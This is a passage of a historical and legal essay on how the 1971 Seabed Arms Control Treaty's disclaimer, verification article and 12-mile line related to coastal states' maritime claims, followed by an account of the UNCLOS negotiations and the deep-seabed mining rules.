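| "territorial seas and contiguous zones" | The width and legal status of both zones, which the 12-mile figure might otherwise seem to settle |
| "inter alia" ("among other things") | Claims to waters that the list does not name, such as historic waters and fishing zones |
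| "continental shelves" | Each country's position on its rights over the shelf and on where the shelf ends |

The phrase about conventions added the most, because the October disclaimer covered claims but did not mention a government's attitude to the 1958 Convention, even though Article II depended on that convention. The other phrases mostly name things that the general words "waters" and "sea-bed" already covered. They were still useful to a diplomat who had to assure a parliament that the treaty would not affect the country's continental shelf.

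The revised draft as a whole incorporated amendments from Argentina, Canada and Mexico, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Telegram 55038 From the Department of State* (1970). Only the punctuation of Article IV changed between that draft and the final treaty.

Article III, on verification, is one of two other provisions that serve a similar purpose on narrower subjects. It gives parties a right to observe one another's activities beyond the seabed zone. The April draft required them to respect a coastal state's "sovereign or exclusive rights" to the natural resources of its shelf. In the final version, they must have due regard for rights under international law generally, including the freedoms of the high seas and coastal states' rights to explore and exploit their shelves. The final wording balances the interests of navies and coastal states without ranking them.

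Article IX preserves obligations under treaties that create nuclear-free zones. A Latin American country bound by the Treaty of Tlatelolco, for example, cannot use the 12-mile exemption to put nuclear weapons off its own coast.

### An example with three coastal states

Three hypothetical parties to the treaty claim territorial seas of 3, 12 and 200 miles. They resemble the United States, the Soviet Union and the Latin American countries that claimed sovereignty out to 200 miles (Treves lists Argentina, Brazil, Ecuador, El Salvador, Panama and Uruguay). In this example, nobody disputes their baselines, and no other treaty limits their weapons. The table shows who may place a nuclear weapon on the seabed at each distance from the baseline.

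| Distance | Off the 3-mile state | Off the 12-mile state | Off the 200-mile state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 miles | The coastal state, or an ally with its permission | The coastal state, or an ally with its permission | The coastal state, or an ally with its permission |
| 5 miles | The coastal state only | The coastal state; an ally with permission only if these are territorial waters | The coastal state; an ally with permission only if these are territorial waters |
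| 50 miles | No party | No party | No party, including the coastal state |

Waters 2 miles off the coast of each of the three states are within a territorial sea that everyone recognises, so the treaty does not require any of them to concede a claim.

The state that claims a 3-mile territorial sea regards the water 5 miles off its coast as high seas. It may still put a weapon on the seabed there, but other parties may not. It gains this advantage without claiming a wider territorial sea or recognizing the other two states' wider claims.

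The 12-mile and 200-mile states may also place weapons 5 miles from their own shores. They consider themselves sovereign there, but their exemption does not depend on sovereignty, because Article I exempts a coastal state throughout the seabed zone. The 3-mile state can therefore accept that these weapons are legal under the treaty while still treating the water above them as high seas. The two states with wider claims have not given up any territory or gained recognition of their claims.

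The case is harder if the 12-mile state invites an ally to place a weapon 5 miles from shore. The 12-mile state would say the ban does not apply because the seabed there lies beneath its territorial waters. The 3-mile state would say that territorial waters end 3 miles from shore, so the ally has broken the treaty. Article IV cannot settle the question because it preserves both positions.

The negotiators brought this problem into the treaty when they closed the gap between narrow territorial seas and the 12-mile line. They exempted territorial waters, which made the legality of an ally's weapon depend on the disputed width of those waters. They could have avoided this by exempting the coastal state and any country it authorised throughout the 12 miles. The Dutch delegate, Eschauzier, had asked for such a rule in October 1969. The ambiguity affects only foreign weapons placed in a disputed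 belt with the coastal state's permission, so it leaves most of the ban intact.

None of the three states may place a weapon on the seabed at 50 miles, whatever its view of the water's legal status. The 3-mile and 12-mile states give up a possible use of what they consider the international seabed, without accepting the 200-mile claim. The 200-mile state gives up more, because it promises not to arm seabed that it considers its own. That promise doesn't strengthen or weaken its claim.

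Inspection is harder to separate from the territorial claim. At 50 miles from shore, every party has a treaty right to observe the others' seabed activities. The state claiming 200 miles may regard an inspecting ship as an intruder in its territorial waters, while the state claiming 3 miles considers the ship to be on the high seas. Article III requires due regard for rights recognised under international law, but the two governments disagree about which rights those are. By the treaty's 1977 review, no party had needed its procedures for complaints and further verification, so no such dispute had tested the wording.

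### Countries outside the 1958 Convention

A country can join the Seabed Arms Control Treaty without joining the 1958 Convention, but Article II still requires it to use the Convention's measuring rules. Leonard said on 30 October 1969 that the reference to the Convention "in no way implies" that such a country would be joining the Convention or bound by it. The rules apply to that country as terms of the weapons treaty, so it could measure the weapons ban from one baseline and its fishing zone from another.

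Some governments still disliked the reference. Kikhia of Libya told the Seabed Committee in November that the reference should not imply that the international community accepted the 1958 Convention, according to the UN General Assembly's *Summary Record of the Sixteenth Meeting* (1969). Beesley of Canada replied that the same reservation applied to nearly all United Nations conventions. Beesley was right that few conventions have universal support, but most are not used to set a boundary for countries that never joined them. The words added to Article IV the following April addressed Kikhia's concern directly.

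The disclaimer works less well when the measuring rules are uncertain, as they were for the historic waters the Soviet Union claimed. Article IV protects both the Soviet claim and the American refusal to recognise it, so it cannot determine whether the ban covers the seabed there. According to Treves, the International Law Commission decided in 1977 that historic bays needed no further study in the near future, and the law-of-the-sea negotiators later agreed to let countries exempt disputes over them from compulsory settlement.

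A disclaimer can safely preserve two incompatible positions only if the treaty can operate without choosing between them. Disagreement about the width of a territorial sea usually does not affect the weapons ban, because Article II sets its own line. But Article II provides no substitute for a disputed baseline.

### The 24-mile contiguous zone

UNCLOS allows a contiguous zone of up to 24 miles from the baseline, twice the width in the 1958 Convention. If the weapons treaty had exempted "the contiguous zone", a government might have argued that its exemption had doubled as well. The final wording of Article II makes this argument very weak because it cites the 1958 Convention by date and gives the distance as 12 miles. The parties would have to amend the treaty to move the line.

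UNCLOS prevails over the 1958 conventions between countries that have joined both. That should not affect the weapons line, because the 1958 rules apply there as part of a different treaty. The effect on baselines is less certain, because UNCLOS lets island nations such as Indonesia draw them around an entire archipelago, which the 1958 Convention did not provide for. If "international law" in Article II includes this newer rule, a large area of seabed between the islands falls inside the baseline and may escape the ban, but much of it remains covered if the 1958 rules control. The disclaimer protects an archipelagic state's claim but does not determine how to measure the seabed zone around that state.

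UNCLOS had a larger effect through its 12-mile territorial sea. A country that adopts this limit no longer has a belt between its territorial waters and the outer edge of the seabed zone. When the United States extended its territorial sea from 3 to 12 miles in December 1988, the treaty began to allow an ally, with American permission, to place a weapon on the seabed 5 miles from the American coast. Neither the treaty's text nor the zone's outer edge had changed, but the exemption in Article I applies to "territorial waters" and so depends on the law of the sea.

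### Can practice change the law despite a disclaimer?

The Joint Chiefs had feared that accepting 12 miles for weapons would help to establish a 12-mile territorial sea. Article IV is a good legal safeguard against that, because conduct creates customary law only when states accept it as law, as the International Court of Justice confirmed in February 1969 in the *North Sea Continental Shelf* cases. A government that observes the 12-mile weapons line is complying with a treaty that expressly provides that the line does not support anyone's territorial claim, so it would be difficult to present its conduct as acceptance of a 12-mile territorial sea.

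The disclaimer in Article IV applies only to "this Treaty". It does not stop governments from passing laws that claim 12 miles, enforcing them, or accepting each other's claims. Under the Antarctic Treaty, activities on the continent have no legal effect on claims while the treaty is in force, but the Seabed Arms Control Treaty has no equivalent rule for activities at sea. Practice outside the treaty could therefore change the law even if everyone respected Article IV.

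That is largely what happened to the 3-mile limit. In August 1979 the *New York Times* reported that the United States had ordered its navy and air force to enter waters where other countries claimed more than 3 miles. By then only 21 other countries accepted the American limit. Treves describes the reaction at the law-of-the-sea conference. The United States called the reports distorted, but repeated that it would accept 12 miles only as part of a general settlement that included passage through straits. The coastal states replied that customary law already allowed 12 miles. Some other delegations supported them and none opposed them, so American resistance may have strengthened the 12-mile rule.

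National claims and the bargaining over straits explain the shift from 3-mile to 12-mile territorial seas much better than the weapons treaty's 12-mile line, which governments had agreed to use only for weapons. Countries claiming 12 miles already far outnumbered those claiming 3 when the law-of-the-sea conference opened in 1973, only about a year and a half after the treaty entered into force. The treaty may still have made the 12-mile figure more familiar, which a disclaimer cannot prevent.

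## Did the disclaimers satisfy the coastal states?

The disclaimers satisfied most coastal states about the width of the territorial sea, although most of the countries that claimed 200 miles stayed out of the treaty or joined late. The disclaimers did less to reassure coastal states about the continental shelf, because the treaty lets every party observe the others' activities on the seabed beyond 12 miles, and much of that seabed is some country's shelf. They can stop governments from citing the treaty as evidence for a maritime claim, but they do not define what a coastal state may do when a foreign ship comes to observe activities on its shelf.

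### Objections to the joint draft

The joint draft of 7 October 1969 started the ban at the outer edge of the widest contiguous zone that the 1958 Convention allowed, which was 12 miles. Argentina claimed 200 miles and did not want a weapons treaty to favour the 12-mile limit. Its position appears in the U.S. Department of State's *Status of the Seabed Disarmament Treaty*, which prints the statements countries made when they signed or joined. In 1970 the Argentine delegate cited speeches going back to the previous October and said that the country had constantly tried to prevent the draft's "sphere of application" from affecting anyone's position on the territorial sea or the continental shelf. Countries outside the Convention, such as Libya, made the related complaint that it was being used as a general standard.

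The October draft also did not ban weapons inside the contiguous zone, so foreign states could place them close to another country's shore. Purver (1976), in *Canada and the Control of Arms on the Seabed*, notes that Britain suggested a simple fix: each state would promise not to place weapons beyond "its" own zone. Instead, the co-chairmen added a paragraph on 30 October that extended the ban to the contiguous zone for every state except the coastal state.

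Inspection caused more trouble. The draft let any party verify another party's activities beyond the line if those activities raised doubts, as long as the inspecting state did not interfere with them or infringe rights under international law, "including the freedoms of the high seas". It did not mention the continental shelf or require the inspecting state to tell the coastal state anything.

Brazil had anticipated this problem in its working paper of 21 August (ENDC/264), printed in the United Nations report on that year's Geneva talks. Brazil started from the fact that only a few countries had the technology to work on the seabed on a large scale. A coastal state might not know that foreigners were operating on its shelf, and might be unable to find out whether international law allowed their activities. Brazil feared that a foreign power could claim to be checking for weapons while threatening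 the coastal state's security or interfering with its exclusive right to exploit the shelf.

Brazil therefore distinguished a passing look from a thorough check. A ship or aircraft could make a "simple and casual observation" during a normal voyage or flight without telling anyone. A state that planned anything more on another country's shelf would have to notify that country first and let it take part. Brazil accepted that checks should not depend on the coastal state's agreement, except for acts that international law already let that state prevent, such as foreign access to installations on its shelf.

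Canada, whose shelf was the second largest after the Soviet Union's, made a similar proposal the day after the joint draft appeared. A state would have to notify the coastal state before starting verification on its shelf or in the water above, and the coastal state would say within a reasonable time whether it wanted to join in. Simple observation was again exempt. A country without the necessary equipment could ask the UN Secretary-General to arrange an inspection by a party that had it.

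Brazil also wanted a way to settle disputes. In a second paper, dated 1 September, it pointed out that the committee had never worked on an agreement that brought foreign inspection into areas under national jurisdiction. Brazil expected disputes over checks above the shelf and inside territorial waters wider than 12 miles. It listed mediation, the International Court of Justice, the Security Council and the Secretary-General as possible remedies.

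Mongolia, which has no coast, was less sympathetic. Its delegate told the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament that if Mongolia's position conflicted with coastal states' interests, this was because Mongolia was thinking of mankind's common concern to keep the seabed peaceful.

### The First Committee debate of late 1969

On 4 November 1969, Araujo Castro of Brazil raised a point of order in the First Committee, asking the Secretariat to make Brazil's two working papers available. The chairman, Agha Shahi of Pakistan, had announced some days earlier that the Geneva documents on the draft treaty were available to delegates, but the Brazilian papers were not among them. Shahi promised a reply in due course, according to the UN General Assembly's *First Committee, 1676th Meeting* (1969).

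That afternoon the committee was discussing the UN Seabed Committee's report, which dealt mainly with legal principles and minerals, rather than the weapons treaty. Delegates nevertheless kept moving between the two subjects. Kestler of Guatemala said that any military activity affecting the seabed was incompatible with its use, and that the rule on peaceful purposes belonged in the new legal regime even if other treaties covered it. He also endorsed a proposal to let coastal states take part in supervising activities just beyond their jurisdiction. Coastal states were therefore asking for much the same right in both negotiations, to be present when foreigners worked near their shelves.

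Countries without a seat in Geneva had little time to study the draft. According to UN General Assembly records, Tanzania told the First Committee that it first had a chance to review the text on 30 October, when the revised version came out. The Seabed Committee held extra meetings once the Geneva report was available, according to the General Assembly, but by then the superpowers had already published two versions.

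Several governments proposed amendments in New York. *24 GA FC*, a United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs list of that session's documents, includes papers from Canada and Brazil on the verification article. Argentina submitted new versions of Articles I and II and proposed adding an Article IV. Mexico and Sweden also submitted papers.

In Resolution 2602 F, adopted on 16 December 1969, the Assembly welcomed the draft treaty but did not approve it. It called on the Geneva committee to continue its work, taking account of the proposals made in New York. The resolution did not bind the co-chairmen, but they wanted the Assembly to endorse the finished treaty, so they had good reason to accommodate countries that had no seat in Geneva.

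### What the objections changed

The April 1970 draft revised Articles I and II and put the disclaimer in a new Article IV. This arrangement matched the outline in Argentina's paper and probably came from Argentina. Canada and Brazil had more influence on Article III, which covers verification.

| Objection | Joint draft, October 1969 | Final treaty |
|---|---|---|
| The boundary depends on a convention that many countries had not joined | The ban begins beyond the Convention's "maximum contiguous zone" | The ban begins beyond a 12-mile "seabed zone", and the Convention supplies only the measuring rules |
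| Foreign states could place weapons close to shore | No ban inside the zone until the revision of 30 October | The ban applies there to other states, except beneath the coastal state's territorial waters |
| Foreigners could inspect a shelf without telling the coastal state | The coastal state has no special role | The coastal state may join consultations and any agreed inspection |
| The draft protects navies but not shelf rights | It names only the freedoms of the high seas | It also names coastal states' rights to explore and exploit their shelves |
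| Nobody can settle disputes about inspection | Consultation only, with the Security Council added on 30 October | Consultation, then the Security Council |

Under Article III, any party may observe another's activities beyond the seabed zone if it does not interfere with them. If it still has reasonable doubts, it must consult the state responsible. If the doubts remain, it notifies the other parties, and those concerned cooperate on any further steps they agree on, which may include inspection. Parties in the region, "including any coastal State", have a right to take part. The last step is referral to the Security Council.

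A separate rule covers objects with no obvious owner. Suppose a foreign ship finds an unmarked structure on the seabed 60 miles off Brazil. The ship may watch and photograph it without telling Brazil. If doubts remain, the ship's government must ask Brazil and the other parties in the region who put the structure there. If nobody can identify the owner, the government may inspect the structure without Brazil's consent, but must invite Brazil to participate. Brazil's paper would have required the ship to give notice before doing more than looking at the structure in passing.

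Coastal states also got their shelf rights into the text, though the protection is weaker than it appears in the table. The October draft barred inspectors from infringing rights under international law, while the final version requires them to have "due regard" for those rights, a phrase Canada had used in its working paper. The shelf rights named in Article III are purely economic, so the article does not address whether a coastal state may keep foreign military equipment off its shelf.

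When the co-chairmen presented the final text, the American delegate said they had changed Article III so that it would not seem to prejudice the law of the sea, and had looked for wording that everyone could accept as "entirely neutral". The Soviet delegate said that the treaty would not prejudge future solutions.

The United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs lists international machinery for verification as another demand of that period. The coastal states got only permission to use "appropriate international procedures" within the United Nations, and the treaty did not create any. It also omitted the mediation and court proceedings that Brazil had suggested, so parties had no agreed judge for disputes over the meaning of Article III.

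### The vote of 7 December 1970

The superpowers spent part of October 1970 gathering sponsors for a resolution commending the treaty. By 28 October twenty members of the Geneva committee, including Argentina, were ready to sponsor it, according to the U.S. *Telegram 2766 From the Mission to the United Nations* (1970). Brazil would vote for the resolution but declined to sponsor it. The U.S. and Soviet delegations had agreed to delete a reference to the freedoms of the seas from the resolution's preamble, probably to avoid offending countries with wide maritime claims. At the Americans' request, Canada's ambassador approached Pardo, who asked about the origins of various clauses but raised no objection.

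One of the concessions on inspection would give neighbours of the United Arab Republic, as Egypt was then called, a right to join consultations. Egypt feared that Israel could insist on being consulted before Egypt took a complaint to the Security Council. It agreed to sponsor the resolution if the superpowers repeated publicly that any UN member could still go straight to the Council.

The Assembly adopted the resolution by 104 votes to 2, with El Salvador and Peru voting against and Ecuador and France abstaining. The UN General Assembly's *1919th Plenary Meeting* (1970) records the speeches.

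El Salvador objected most directly on the law of the sea. Its delegate, Galindo Pohl, who also chaired the Seabed Committee's legal sub-committee, called the reference to the 1958 Convention "gratuitous". He thought it gave the treaty a second purpose, to strengthen certain maritime claims. He also saw no reason to mention the territorial sea when the Assembly was considering a conference on that subject. El Salvador supported the ban itself and would have preferred one that ran from coast to coast.

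Galindo Pohl's objection about the Convention had some merit. The negotiators could have written their own rules for measuring 12 miles, but that would have reopened the baseline disputes they had just avoided. His four drafting objections were weaker, because three of them depended on treating the coastal belt and the area beyond it as the same zone.

De Soto of Peru gave different reasons. He complained that delegations had not had enough time to make their views known, and called the treaty a poor limit on arms because it allowed nuclear weapons in places where there were none yet. He did not mention Peru's 200-mile claim, though he said Peru had already explained its views at length.

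Neither Ecuador nor France explained its abstention at the meeting. Ecuador's 200-mile claim is the most likely reason it abstained. France had never taken its seat in Geneva. Purver cites a French speech of November 1970 in his notes on the verification article, so France may have been dissatisfied with the inspection provisions.

Some of the 104 votes in favour were far from enthusiastic:

- **Indonesia** had not supported the resolution in the First Committee. Sharif, its delegate, said that a country of at least 13,000 islands regarded the seas between them as essential to its security, and that no treaty should encroach on its jurisdiction there. Indonesia was not a party to the 1958 Convention. It had also learned the text only that autumn, because the Geneva committee admitted no observers. Sharif said that the vote did not mean approval of the treaty.
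- **Kuwait** had abstained in the First Committee. Khanachet thought that the Seabed Committee should have debated the draft paragraph by paragraph, and regretted that the negotiators had ignored its competence. Kuwait reserved its position on signing.
- **Chile** voted in favour subject to reservations it had made earlier in the First Committee.

These governments were voting to open the treaty for signature, which did not commit them to joining it. Their later decisions on whether to join are better evidence of what they thought of its disclaimers.

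### Which 200-mile states joined

In May 1970 nine Latin American countries that claimed sovereignty or other rights out to 200 miles issued a joint declaration at Montevideo, defending their right to set their own maritime limits. The U.S. Department of State list shows what each had done by April 1996:

| Country | Vote in December 1970 | Signed | Ratified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nicaragua | No vote recorded | February 1971 | February 1973 |
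| Panama | For | February 1971 | March 1974 |
| Argentina | For | September 1971 | March 1983 |
| Brazil | For | September 1971 | May 1988 |
| Uruguay | For | February 1971 | No |
| Chile | For | No | No |
| Ecuador | Abstained | No | No |
| El Salvador | Against | No | No |
| Peru | Against | No | No |

The list covers only actions taken in Washington. Countries could also join in London or Moscow, as Vietnam did in 1980, so a country's absence from the list doesn't prove it stayed out. France, Indonesia and Kuwait are also missing, but Malta ratified in May 1971, less than three months after the treaty opened for signature.

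A 200-mile claim did not prevent a country from joining. Panama ratified fairly early, as did Nicaragua, which claimed only a fishing zone, and the list shows no declaration from either. They evidently found Article IV sufficient, or did not care enough to add a declaration. Argentina helped shape the text and sponsored the resolution but took more than eleven years to ratify, and Brazil took more than sixteen.

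Argentina, Brazil and Mexico became parties to the Seabed Treaty only after UNCLOS was adopted in 1982. Brazil and Mexico mentioned UNCLOS in the declarations they made at the time, and both may have felt safer once there was general agreement on the rights of coastal states. Argentina's 1983 declaration does not support this explanation, because it repeated the country's 1970 statement and did not mention UNCLOS. Domestic politics may also have caused some of the delay.

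### Declarations and objections

By 1996 the list showed 76 parties. Seven countries had attached statements about their own maritime rights or those of coastal states in general:

| Country | Joined | Main point of its statement | Replies in the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 1972 | Only the coastal state may put permitted weapons on its shelf, and it may inspect or remove other states' devices | The United States agreed only that the treaty leaves existing rights unchanged |
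| India | 1973 | Other countries may not use India's shelf for military purposes, and India may remove or destroy what they put there | The United States disagreed |
| Yugoslavia | 1973 | A state must notify the coastal state before observing above its shelf | The United States objected formally |
| Argentina | 1983 | The treaty cannot strengthen one position on continental shelves at the expense of others | None |
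| Mexico | 1984 | No state has a right to put military equipment of any type on Mexico's shelf, and Mexico may destroy it | The United States, West Germany and Australia disagreed |
| Brazil | 1988 | "Observation" means only what is incidental to normal navigation | The United States and West Germany disagreed |
| China | 1991 | The treaty does not prejudice China's rights in its territorial sea or the adjacent sea and seabed | None |

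Argentina and China mostly restated Article IV, though Argentina was unusually thorough. When it signed in 1971, it quoted the American and Soviet assurances that the treaty was neutral on the law of the sea, and said it treated them as "a formal commitment". Because countries disagreed about how far shelves extended, Article III's protection of shelf rights might also have seemed to favour one definition. Argentina said that the article named those rights only because inspections were likely to affect them most often.

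Brazil and Yugoslavia tried to narrow Article III. In August 1969, Brazil had proposed distinguishing between looking at something in passing and going there to check. The treaty used the word "observation" for both, but Brazil declared that it interpreted the word to mean only looking in passing. The United States answered in 1989 that parties could observe "whether or not" they were on a normal voyage, and that a coastal state could not restrict this unilaterally. West Germany also rejected Brazil's interpretation.

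The American reply to Yugoslavia was harsher. Yugoslavia had asked for the advance notice that Brazil and Canada had sought in 1969 and failed to get. The United States refused to accept this as an interpretation of the treaty. If it was meant as a reservation, the United States considered it both incompatible with the treaty's purpose and too late, since Yugoslavia had sent it four months after ratifying. The United States may have reacted so strongly because advance notice could give a coastal state time to conceal its own violation.

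Canada, India and Mexico raised a larger question about military equipment that the treaty does not ban. If a coastal state controlled all military use of its shelf, it could remove any American submarine-tracking device it found there. The United States told India in 1973 that a coastal state's shelf rights were exclusive only for exploring and exploiting natural resources. India repeated its position in January 1974, and the United States repeated its own in June. In its reply to Mexico, the United States agreed that no party could place nuclear weapons on the Mexican shelf, but rejected the wider claim about military equipment.

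The United States gave Canada a gentler answer. It accepted Canada's premise that the treaty did not affect rights under existing international law, without saying whether Canada had the rights it described. It then pointed to the commitment in the treaty's preamble not to infringe "the freedoms of the high seas", a passage it also quoted to India. The superpowers had removed similar words from the Assembly's resolution in 1970 but left them in the treaty.

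The disclaimer assured the governments that joined that they would not weaken their maritime claims by doing so. India's statement shows this most clearly. India wrote that Article IV protected every party's position on the law of the sea, and it joined on that basis. In the same statement, it claimed a right to destroy foreign devices on its shelf. The United States could reject that claim and still have India as a party to the weapons ban. The disclaimer moved the dispute over the shelf into declarations and diplomatic notes, where neither side could obtain a ruling. In 1989 Brazil and the United States still disagreed about how closely a state could examine the seabed off another country's coast without asking, a question Brazil had raised twenty years earlier.

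## What happened to the common-heritage negotiations after the weapons treaty was concluded?

The negotiations over ownership and mining produced a convention more than eleven years after the General Assembly approved the weapons treaty, and it entered into force twelve years after that. The convention created an agency to manage deep-seabed mining, as Malta had wanted. As of December 2026, the agency still has no rules for commercial mining and no mining revenue to share.

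### The moratorium of December 1969

On 15 December 1969, the day before it welcomed the draft weapons treaty, the Assembly adopted Resolution 2574, whose four parts dealt with the rest of Malta's proposal. United Nations voting records show near-unanimity on further drafting and study, and a deep split on everything else:

| Part | What the Assembly did | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
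| A | Asked governments whether they wanted a law-of-the-sea conference | 65 | 12 | 30 |
| B | Told the Seabed Committee to draft a declaration of principles within a year | 109 | 0 | 1 |
| C | Ordered a further study of international machinery for the seabed | 100 | 0 | 11 |
| D | Declared a moratorium on exploitation | 62 | 28 | 28 |

The UN General Assembly (1969, part D) declared that until an international regime existed, states and companies were "bound to refrain from all activities of exploitation" on the seabed beyond national jurisdiction. It also declared that no one was to recognise a claim to that seabed or its resources.

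The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and Japan voted against the moratorium, so it lacked the support of the countries most likely to mine the seabed. The votes in favour came mostly from Latin America, Africa and Asia, and made up barely half of the 118 cast.

The Assembly can only make recommendations on a matter like this, so the word "bound" created no legal obligation for a government that had voted no. American delegates also argued that a moratorium would encourage coastal states to claim more seabed. They had a point, because the ban applied only beyond national jurisdiction, and a government that wanted to allow drilling in deep water could claim the area as part of its continental shelf.

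U.S. officials had spent much of 1969 arguing over their own proposal for a moratorium on new claims to the seabed. State Department summaries show that in June a senior official rejected a recommendation to keep pursuing the idea. Later that summer, officials from several departments told Senator Henry Jackson that they all agreed a moratorium was needed. In December the departments were still divided over the moratorium and the edge of the continental shelf, and Kissinger wrote "Why?" in the margin of a memorandum describing the disagreement.

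### The Declaration of Principles

American policy changed in May 1970, when President Nixon proposed that all countries give up their claims to seabed resources below a depth of 200 metres and regard those resources as the common heritage of mankind. A US draft convention followed in August. It would have had coastal states manage the outer part of the continental margin as trustees and pass on some of the revenue for international development.

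The UN Seabed Committee still could not agree on principles. On 1 December Kaplan of Canada reminded the First Committee that three years of study and discussion had not laid the foundation for a legal regime, according to UN General Assembly records. But by then the Seabed Committee's chairman, Amerasinghe of Ceylon, had produced a compromise text through private consultations. One delegate told the First Committee that many of those consulted had shown a will to compromise that seemed to be missing at earlier sessions (UN General Assembly, 1970). Amerasinghe's main helper, Galindo Pohl of El Salvador, explained to the Assembly a few days later why his country was voting against the weapons treaty.

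The Assembly adopted the text as Resolution 2749 on 17 December 1970, ten days after approving the weapons treaty. The vote was 108 to none with 14 abstentions, according to the United Nations. The United States voted in favour and the Soviet Union abstained.

The UN General Assembly's *Declaration of Principles Governing the Sea-Bed and the Ocean Floor* (1970) makes the seabed beyond national jurisdiction and its resources the common heritage of mankind. No state may claim sovereignty over any part of it. A "generally agreed upon" treaty was to set up a regime, with machinery to run it, and ensure that states shared the benefits equitably, with particular regard to developing countries.

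According to the preamble, the area's precise limits "are yet to be determined", so coastal states could still shrink the common heritage by extending their claims.

Principle 8 reserves the area exclusively for peaceful purposes, "without prejudice" to disarmament measures that may apply to "a broader area". This wording accommodated the weapons treaty, whose ban starts 12 miles from shore and so covers much of the national shelf. The principle also calls for one or more further agreements to put peaceful use into effect and to take a step towards keeping the arms race off the seabed. Governments have concluded no such agreement since the 1971 treaty.

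The Declaration also protects coastal states more than the weapons treaty does. It calls for consultations with them about exploration and mining in their region, whereas the treaty lets a foreign ship observe activities on a country's shelf without telling anyone.

The Declaration left open whether a country could mine before the new regime existed. Under principle 3, nobody may acquire rights "incompatible with the international regime to be established". Many developing countries took this to confirm the moratorium. The United States took it as guidance for a future treaty and held that mining in the meantime remained a freedom of the high seas. That disagreement is still the legal basis of the dispute over American mining licences.

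### How one conference came to cover everything

In part A of its 1969 resolution, the Assembly began to combine the ocean subjects that Stevenson had wanted to keep apart. Malta's draft concerned the limit of the deep seabed, but an amendment widened the proposed conference to cover the high seas, the continental shelf, the territorial sea, the contiguous zone and fishing.

This made good technical sense, because the limit of the deep seabed depended on how far the shelf extended. Many countries also had a political reason. They had become independent after the 1958 conference and wanted to revise rules they had played no part in writing. The Latin American states with 200-mile claims wanted a conference that could recognise those claims, which this one could do.

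A year later the Assembly called the conference in Resolution 2750, adopted on the same day as the Declaration. Part A, on the effects of seabed mining on countries that export minerals, passed by 104 votes to none with 16 abstentions. Part B, on landlocked countries, passed by 111 to none with 11 abstentions. Part C, which convened the conference and set its agenda, passed by 108 to 7 with 6 abstentions, according to the United Nations. The Soviet Union and its allies cast the votes against Part C. They wanted a 12-mile territorial sea and free passage, but did not want to reopen the 1958 conventions to get them.

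The United States accepted the broad agenda, probably because it had little choice. A right to sail through other countries' straits would be of little use unless those countries signed the treaty granting it, and most of them would not attend a conference confined to the subjects that interested the superpowers.

The preparations took longer than planned. The United Nations reported that the First Committee considered a draft resolution in 1972 to hold a "comprehensive conference" in 1974. The General Assembly adopted the final mandate at its *2169th Plenary Meeting* (1973) on 16 November 1973. The vote was 117 to none with 10 abstentions, according to *U.N. General Assembly Resolution on the Seabed* (1974). Brazil, Portugal and several Soviet allies were among the abstainers.

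### The package deal

The conference opened in December 1973 with a short session on procedure and began its substantive work in Caracas the following June. Under a "gentleman's agreement", delegates were not to vote on matters of substance until they had exhausted every effort at consensus. They also treated the whole text as a package, so no article was final until all of them were. The convention allows reservations only where an article expressly permits them, so a country could not join and then opt out of the parts it disliked.

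This is issue linkage on a very large scale, and the main exchanges were these:

| Group | What it gained | What it accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Naval powers | "Transit passage" through straits, which lets submarines stay submerged and aircraft fly over | A 12-mile territorial sea |
| Coastal states | A 200-mile exclusive economic zone, with control of its fish and minerals | Freedom of navigation and overflight in the zone |
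| States with wide shelves | Shelf rights beyond 200 miles | Payments on what they produce there |
| Developing countries | An international agency for the deep seabed | A much smaller international area |

Delegates understood the connections well. At a meeting of AALCO, a consultative organisation of Asian and African governments, one speaker described two popular demands as "plain rhetoric" for anyone who wanted a widely accepted treaty. The demands were to allow only innocent passage through straits and to create a seabed agency with full discretion, answerable only to a majority like the Assembly's.

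Negotiations on different subjects moved at different speeds. In *Legal provisions of COM(1977)139* (1977), the European Commission judged that most delegations could probably accept the text of Committee II, which dealt with the territorial sea, straits, the economic zone and the shelf. The seabed negotiators had spent much of the fifth session in 1976 on procedure because the debate was so polarised. The parts that interested navies and fishing fleets were therefore delayed for years until there was an agreement on mining.

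On 23 April 1982 the conference met to decide whether it had exhausted its efforts at general agreement and could begin voting. The United Nations' *174th meeting* (1982) shows that the package was still fragile. Kozyrev of the Soviet Union complained that the president's latest amendments appeared to undermine what delegates had already agreed. De Soto of Peru, who chaired the Group of 77 developing countries, pressed the meeting to settle the question so the conference could move on.

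A week later, on 30 April, the conference adopted UNCLOS by 130 votes to 4, with 17 abstentions. The United States, Israel, Turkey and Venezuela voted against. The Soviet Union, Britain and West Germany abstained, so the text passed without the support of several countries that had the technology to mine the seabed.

### The mining system of Part XI

Part XI of UNCLOS puts mining of the seabed beyond national jurisdiction ("the Area") under the International Seabed Authority. The 1982 rules set up a "parallel system", a compromise between countries that wanted the Authority to do all the mining and those that wanted it only to issue licences.

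A company that wanted to mine needed a member state to sponsor it. The company had to survey an area large enough for two mines and divide it into two parts of equal estimated value. The Authority would choose one part to reserve for developing countries or for the Enterprise, a mining company that the Authority would own, and the applicant company would receive the other. Because the company did not know which part it would keep, it had good reason to divide the area fairly. The Authority would also get a surveyed site without paying for the survey.

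Several other rules were meant to make the reserved sites usable and protect exporters on land:

- Member states had to finance the Enterprise's first mine, half through interest-free loans and half by guaranteeing its debts.
- Companies had to sell the Enterprise their mining technology on fair commercial terms if it could not buy equivalent technology on the open market.
- A company paid $500,000 to apply and $1 million a year after that. Once production began, it could choose to pay 5% of the value of the metals, rising to 12% after ten years, or a lower charge plus a share of its profits.
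- For an interim period, a ceiling tied to world demand for nickel limited production from the seabed.

The ceiling on seabed production addressed Pardo's worry that seabed metals would ruin poor countries that export minerals. It allowed seabed mines to supply all the growth in nickel demand over the five years before production began, and 60% of the growth after that. If the world used 700,000 tonnes of nickel a year and demand grew by 3% annually, demand would be about 811,000 tonnes after five years, which would allow 111,000 tonnes from the seabed. Ten years later demand would be about 1,091,000 tonnes, and 60% of the further growth would add 167,000 tonnes, raising the ceiling to about 279,000. Each mine could produce up to 46,500 tonnes of nickel a year, so there would be room for about six, with part of the total set aside for the Enterprise.

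### The American refusal

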